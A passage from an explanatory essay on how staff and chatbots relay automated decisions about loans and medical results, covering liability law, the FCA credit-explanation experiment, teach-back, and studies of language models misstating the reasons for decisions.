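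Courts have said little about this. Guha and Mello, in *Understanding Liability Risk Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions to study on physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which the court relied on a software licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting heart scans. Developers have an obvious reason to put such a term in every licence, but the clinic's staff may be unable to interpret the output, and a patient never sees the licence.

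Developers are more exposed to liability when no clinician is involved. US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, but in May 2025 a federal court held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot could count as one in a design defect claim. The case settled the following January. In *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, Evans and Pasquale think that software regulated as a medical device also looks like a product.

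### New product rules in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers of defective products are strictly liable, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Santangelo and colleagues point to two changes that help people who can't inspect a model. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption.

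If Clara lived in the EU, this would help her if the program itself had displayed "97% certain", but much less if it had worked as described. A program that flags 9% of healthy people, and is documented as doing so, is not obviously defective because a nurse exaggerated what a flag means. Better access to the company's records might only confirm that the mistake happened at the clinic.

Ana cannot claim compensation under the Directive, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses such as a more expensive loan. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but formally withdrew it in October 2025. Claims against the nurse, the surgeon or the hospital therefore still depend on national law.

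Clara's best claim depends mostly on where the mistake began:

| What went wrong | Most promising defendant |
|---|---|
| The program displayed a false figure | The company, and perhaps the hospital if it had reason to doubt the figure |
| The company supplied correct error rates, but the hospital never taught staff what a flag means | The hospital |
| The nurse knew what a flag means and exaggerated | The hospital as employer, or the nurse |
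| The surgeon never checked what Clara believed | The surgeon, or the hospital as employer |

These answers are likely rather than settled, and more than one can be true at once. To find out which row applies to her, Clara would need to know what the screen showed and what the nurse said. The hospital can probably retrieve what the screen showed, but unless somebody wrote down the conversation, it will be her word against the nurse's.

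### Blame and legal liability

The nurse might become what Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch, calls a *moral crumple zone*. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The blame falls on the operator, who was the nearest person but had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

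Workers expect to be blamed. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* predicted that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, another psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation and could not tell from Jordanian law who else would be. Both psychiatrists make the final decision themselves, so their predictions are weak evidence about staff who only relay one. The Shucle drivers are a better example, since passengers' ratings can count against them for a detour the software chose.

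Legal liability often falls on the organisation rather than on junior staff. Air Canada paid Moffatt, a health board was the defendant in Montgomery's case, and the courts in Idaho and Arkansas held state agencies responsible, not the assessors who had visited people's homes. An injured person also has a practical reason to sue the employer, which is more likely than a nurse or clerk to be able to pay. The moral crumple zone is therefore mostly wrong for junior staff as a claim about who pays compensation.

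It fits doctors better, at least in the United States. Shinal sued Toms personally. The learned intermediary doctrine and licences like HeartWise's also move responsibility from the maker towards the clinician. If the clinician can't evaluate the software, this comes close to what Elish describes.

One party can also compensate the victim while another is blamed. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with members of the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Clara's nurse is very unlikely to be prosecuted, but a hospital that compensates Clara could still discipline the nurse for the conversation, even if the hospital never explained what a flag meant.

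## Measures that keep a relayed explanation accurate

Clara's nurse would have found it harder to exaggerate if the clinic had also given Clara a sheet that read "about 9 in 100 patients with this result have cancer". Printing the explanation costs very little and stops staff from dropping, changing or replacing the reasons. Organisations need other measures to improve reasons that were already wrong or vague when they left the system, and to stop customers from misreading them.

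### Handing over the text

In Bhabra's study, doctors lost almost no information when they had a printed sheet, and orthopaedic patients understood far more when they had a form written for their own operation. A printed sheet also makes it risky for staff to mask the real reason for a decision with a different one. For example, a loan consultant can hardly blame a new income threshold while the customer is holding a page that lists overdrafts as the reason.

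An explanation as vague as "unstable financial situation" is no use even when staff copy it exactly. Someone has to write a page that is both readable and complete, but making it more readable can make it less complete. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT simplified its own information for ear, nose and throat patients. The text became 43.6% more readable, but its quality score fell by 11.6%. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied Korean consent forms for liver surgery. The edited forms had shorter sentences and scored better on two measures of readability, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*.

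Someone who knows the subject has to compare the simplified explanation with the original before the organisation prints it. This is manageable for loan refusals because most of the wording can stay the same between customers, while software fills in the facts.

### Explanations that staff can pass on

The 16 US workers who described their AI systems to Lee and colleagues also designed the explanations they would have liked. Each worker spent about an hour with a pack of cards covering what an explanation contains, what form it takes, when it appears and whether the user can respond to it (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024, *The AI-DEC*).

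All five bank employees designed explanations to help them plan what to do next. One loan officer wanted "test functions" for trying out changes to an application, such as checking whether the customer could borrow more or would still avoid an inspection. The officer also wanted the customer's debt-to-income ratio and credit scores, with a list of saving strategies and other loans. Three of the five designed explanations to pass on to others. A doctor in the study designed one version of an explanation for colleagues, with figures and alternatives, and another for patients, with diagrams and metaphors.

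A test function would let clerks answer questions that a printed page with one counterfactual doesn't cover. If Ana asked about two overdrafts instead of three, her clerk could enter the change and see that the system would still refuse her. The clerk would need access to the model but wouldn't need to understand it. Metaphors are riskier, because a clerk who invents one adds content that nobody has checked, so the developers should supply them.

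These were designs on cards. Nobody built them or tested them with customers, so they show what staff would like to have but not whether customers would be better informed.

### The FCA's experiment

The best evidence about customers comes from the UK's financial regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit. Each person saw five applicants' profiles, one at a time, along with an algorithm-assisted decision and an explanation of that decision. For each one, they chose whether to accept or challenge the decision, and they earned money for each correct answer.

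The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of its five decisions were correct, one an approval and the other a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm used a debt collection record, but the applicant's profile showed that there wasn't one.
- It refused somebody with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone.
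- It refused somebody without considering their income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The *data-centric* explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but did not show which items mattered. The *features-based* explanation listed only the factors the algorithm had used and showed how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt. A third kind combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

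| Share who judged correctly | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
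| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

(Some of these figures come from rounded differences and may be a point out.)

People who saw all the data were slightly worse at spotting the wrong record, but much better at challenging faulty logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that a longer list may make a wrong entry harder to notice, and that people who have been shown how the algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic instead of whether that logic makes sense. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered the share of people who challenged the single-factor refusal from 71% to 59%, which fits the second suggestion.

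The people who judged worst were more confident than those who judged best. They were also more likely to think they had enough information (78% of those who saw the rule, against 62% of the data-centric group). A bank that only asked customers which explanation they preferred might well choose the one that made them least able to challenge a bad decision.

The data-centric explanation came out ahead overall partly because two of the three errors were in logic. If a bank's mistakes were nearly all mistyped figures, a short list of the factors used would do slightly better. The experiment had only one example of each error, though, and "wrong" meant the decision differed from the researchers' own predictions. Participants also read the explanation themselves, with the applicant's correct details beside it. A customer listening to a clerk has a harder task, so the percentages probably don't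 apply at a bank counter. An explanation can still be tested the same way, by planting an error and counting how many people object.

### Training staff

Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2020, recommends training for "implementers", the staff who use a model's results. The training should cover the basics of machine learning, the limits, risks and benefits of these systems, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. This suits staff who make the final decision, such as doctors or recruiters, better than staff who only relay one, such as loan consultants.

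Staff also need facts about the particular system. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They wanted to know which patients the model had been trained on, so that clinicians could tell whether their own patient was similar. They also wanted performance figures that were meaningful in practice, specific warnings about misuse, and brief information with optional detail. In one case from the paper, a tool built to estimate the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment was used to choose the first treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

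The participants reviewed three existing formats for such information and thought none was enough by itself. One format, Model Facts, is based partly on the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and harms. The interviews recorded what participants asked for, but nobody tested whether clinicians who received it would explain results more accurately.

Training works best for knowledge that stays the same from case to case. Most of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer taught could interpret a positive mammogram after one session, and a nurse could learn just as quickly what a flag means at a particular clinic. A course can't teach a clerk why the system refused Ana, but it can teach the clerk what the sheet does and doesn't cover, and when to admit not knowing.

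### Asking the customer to explain it back

In teach-back, the clerk asks Ana to explain in her own words why the bank refused her and what she can do about it, then corrects any mistakes. If she wrongly answers that her income was too low, the clerk knows there has been a misunderstanding.

Fink and colleagues (2010) tested repeat-back, a version of teach-back, in a randomised trial with 575 patients awaiting surgery at US veterans' hospitals. Patients who had to repeat the main points scored 71.4% on a test of understanding, against 68.2% for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, so teach-back is worth a few minutes but can't make up for a poor explanation.

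The staff in that trial were explaining medicine that they or their colleagues understood. A clerk who thinks "unstable financial situation" means low income would tell Ana that her wrong answer was right. Teach-back can catch the clerk's mistake only if the clerk checks Ana's answer against written reasons. A supervisor could also use teach-back in training, by asking the clerk to explain a sample refusal before the clerk meets any customers.

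### Sending the customer to somebody who can change the decision

If an applicant notices that two of her overdrafts were the bank's mistake, someone has to correct the record and run the application again, as well as explain the decision clearly. A specialist who can only repeat the reasons is just another intermediary, so specialists need access to the file, a way to rerun the model and the authority to overrule it.

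The referral shouldn't depend on the clerk's willingness to ask for help. The junior doctors in Dublin often didn't ask, and a new bank employee in the AI-DEC study felt uncomfortable repeatedly going to the manager with questions and wanted the explanation to show how experienced colleagues had handled similar cases. Putting a name and telephone number on the customer's sheet avoids relying on the clerk to ask.

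Organisations also have to say plainly that there is a human review. In the FCA's experiment, the algorithm flagged high-risk applicants for a person to check, but at most about 46% of participants in any group picked the correct description of the algorithm's role.

A reviewer may simply agree with the software. Doctors in Xu and colleagues' skin disease study depended on the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis, so a reviewer should probably read the file before looking at the system's result. None of the research described here measures how often such reviews correct a decision. A bank could find out by counting the refusals its specialists overturn and recording the reasons.

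### Replacing the intermediary with a chatbot

If staff explain badly because they lack knowledge and time, software might do better. Allen and colleagues propose handing the second consent conversation, usually a junior doctor's job, to a chatbot they call Consent-GPT. In their example, Jane has agreed in principle to an operation to block her fallopian tubes. She can question the chatbot whenever she likes in the weeks before the operation. If it can't resolve a concern, it refers the concern to her doctor. It also sends Jane and the doctor a transcript, and the doctor briefly confirms her consent on the day.

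They answer several objections:

- **The chatbot may state falsehoods fluently.** Junior doctors make mistakes too, and a transcript lets somebody find the chatbot's. Hospitals should test its accuracy before using it.
- **Patients may not trust it with private information.** Hospitals already protect electronic records, and the same rules would cover transcripts. Whether patients would trust it needs more research.
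- **Patients may click through without reading.** The app could ask questions to check that they are paying attention, which would be a form of teach-back.
- **A chatbot can't judge its own competence or take responsibility.** The treating doctor would remain responsible and would have to review what it told the patient.

Allen and colleagues conclude that a chatbot would probably be better wherever delegation to a junior doctor is acceptable now, and that doctors might one day have a duty to use it. Their case is strong on record-keeping, since a transcript would have settled what Clara's nurse told her. It is weaker on the last objection, because delegates are supposed to recognise what they don't know, and a doctor who has to read every transcript closely may save little time. The paper's sample explanation also lists six risks of Jane's operation but omits pain. The chatbot discusses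 pain only after Jane complains about the omission, so a patient who didn't think of it might never have heard about it.

Trials since then have been encouraging but small. Dababneh and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of AI in consent. In one trial, patients understood the risks of a procedure significantly better with AI than with a doctor's explanation alone. In another, on vasectomy, AI shortened consultations from 10.6 minutes to 7.7, and clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 instead of 6.7, based on their own impressions rather than a test. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials. In most of the other studies, experts graded the chatbot's answers without involving patients. In one of those, ChatGPT made up 37% of its references.

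Accuracy seems to suffer most when a model adds to its source text. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study of GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of readers felt they understood better, but errors appeared where the model went beyond the original text.

### How accurately language models explain a refusal

Unlike Jane's chatbot, which could draw on a great deal of published medicine, a chatbot that explains a loan refusal has only the system's output to work from. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well it turns feature attributions into prose.

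In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, giving them the three largest factors behind each decision. They then checked whether the explanations correctly described each factor as helping or hurting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right for 98.6% of factors, GPT-4.1 for 94.4% and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. If mistakes were independent, Claude would get all three factors right in about 96% of explanations and GPT-4o mini in about 36%. More expensive models were generally more accurate, so a bank that chose the cheapest model would probably mislead the most customers.

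In 86% of these errors, the model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. This mistake would lead Ana to wait for a pay rise. Some errors came from the model's prior assumptions. In one dataset, one to five years' experience counted in employees' favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in this range, so the model described the most important factor correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. In other cases, a model invented a problem that fit the decision, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

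Claude, the most accurate model, still treated groups differently when it knew applicants' race. Of its explanations for non-white law school applicants, 38% included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The statement was true, but under the 250-word limit, explanations that included it covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

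Software can catch many errors of direction before anyone reads an explanation. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) deliberately started with the worst of four batches, in which 31 of 100 explanations contained an error. A language model extracted each claim from the text, a simple program compared the claims with the attributions, and the language model rewrote any text that didn't match. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of rewriting left only three faulty explanations. When the researchers added a second checker to make the text flow better, at least 25 still had errors, partly because its advice sometimes contradicted the attributions. An organisation that edits its explanations for style should therefore check the facts after that editing.

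This check compares the text with the attributions, not with the model that made the decision. A text can also mention every factor and still misstate whether one of them raised or lowered the model's output. In *NEURON* (2026), explanations written for clinicians covered about 94% of the total attribution, but that figure doesn't measure whether they gave each factor's direction correctly.

Well-written explanations may also fail to help. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested high-scoring explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised readers' confidence and made unreliable forecasts harder to notice. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the FCA's results.

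### When one model rewrites another's text

A bank might use one language model to write the reasons, another to shorten them and a third to translate them. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a much longer chain. Gemini 3.0 Flash received a 195-word news story containing 26 facts and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, an average of 34% of the facts remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

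Bhabra's doctors lost about as much in a single spoken handover, but they relied on memory, while the model had access to the previous text. Names and places mostly stayed in the text along the chain, but hedges, quotations and sources soon disappeared. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found a similar problem with repeated machine translation, where longer chains often caused more distortion. As a precaution, every model should work from the original reasons, not the previous model's version. If the explanation must include a warning about reliability, software should insert it word for word at the end.

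### A script for Ana's refusal

Here is what Ana's clerk could read out, and then hand over, in place of "unstable financial situation":

> Our scoring system refused this loan. Nobody in this branch made the decision, and we can't change it here. The system used only three facts. Your income of £60,000 counted in your favour, while your 10 months in your current job and three overdrafts in the past year counted against you. It didn't look at your savings or your rent, for example. With one overdraft instead of three, and no other changes, it would have approved the loan. I can't promise that for a future application, because your details or our rules may change. I also don't know why the bank gives overdrafts so much weight. If any of these facts is wrong, or the system has missed something important, Maya Grant in lending review can correct your record and change the decision. Maya's number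 is on this sheet, which is yours to keep.

The clerk can read the sheet to Ana without understanding the formula. If the clerk asks her to explain the refusal back and she blames her income, they can both see from the sheet that she is mistaken. Ana hears "three overdrafts" but remembers only one, so she calls the number on the sheet. Once Maya corrects the record, Ana's score reaches 620 and the bank approves the loan.

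The script leaves out the formula because people in the FCA's experiment were worse at challenging bad decisions when they saw the formula. It mentions information the system did not use because people who saw unused data were the best at noticing that something relevant was missing.

Ben needs the same script with different facts, including his own counterfactual, that he would have got the loan if he had been in his job for 50 months. Software should fill in these details for each customer so that a clerk never has to work out which reasons apply.

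With a more complex model, the bank should keep the counterfactual, because it can run the changed application to check the result. It would have to be more careful about the reasons, and the script should present them as an estimate if two explanation methods disagree about which factor mattered most. If the decision came from a language model that gives different answers to the same application, the bank can't honestly promise that one or two fewer overdrafts would have changed the result.

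Nobody has tested this script. Before using it, the bank could read it to two groups of volunteers, one hearing a version with one fact deliberately wrong and the other hearing a refusal that ignored something important. It could then count how many volunteers ask for a review. If most accept the refusal, the bank should rewrite the script, even if the volunteers say it was clear.
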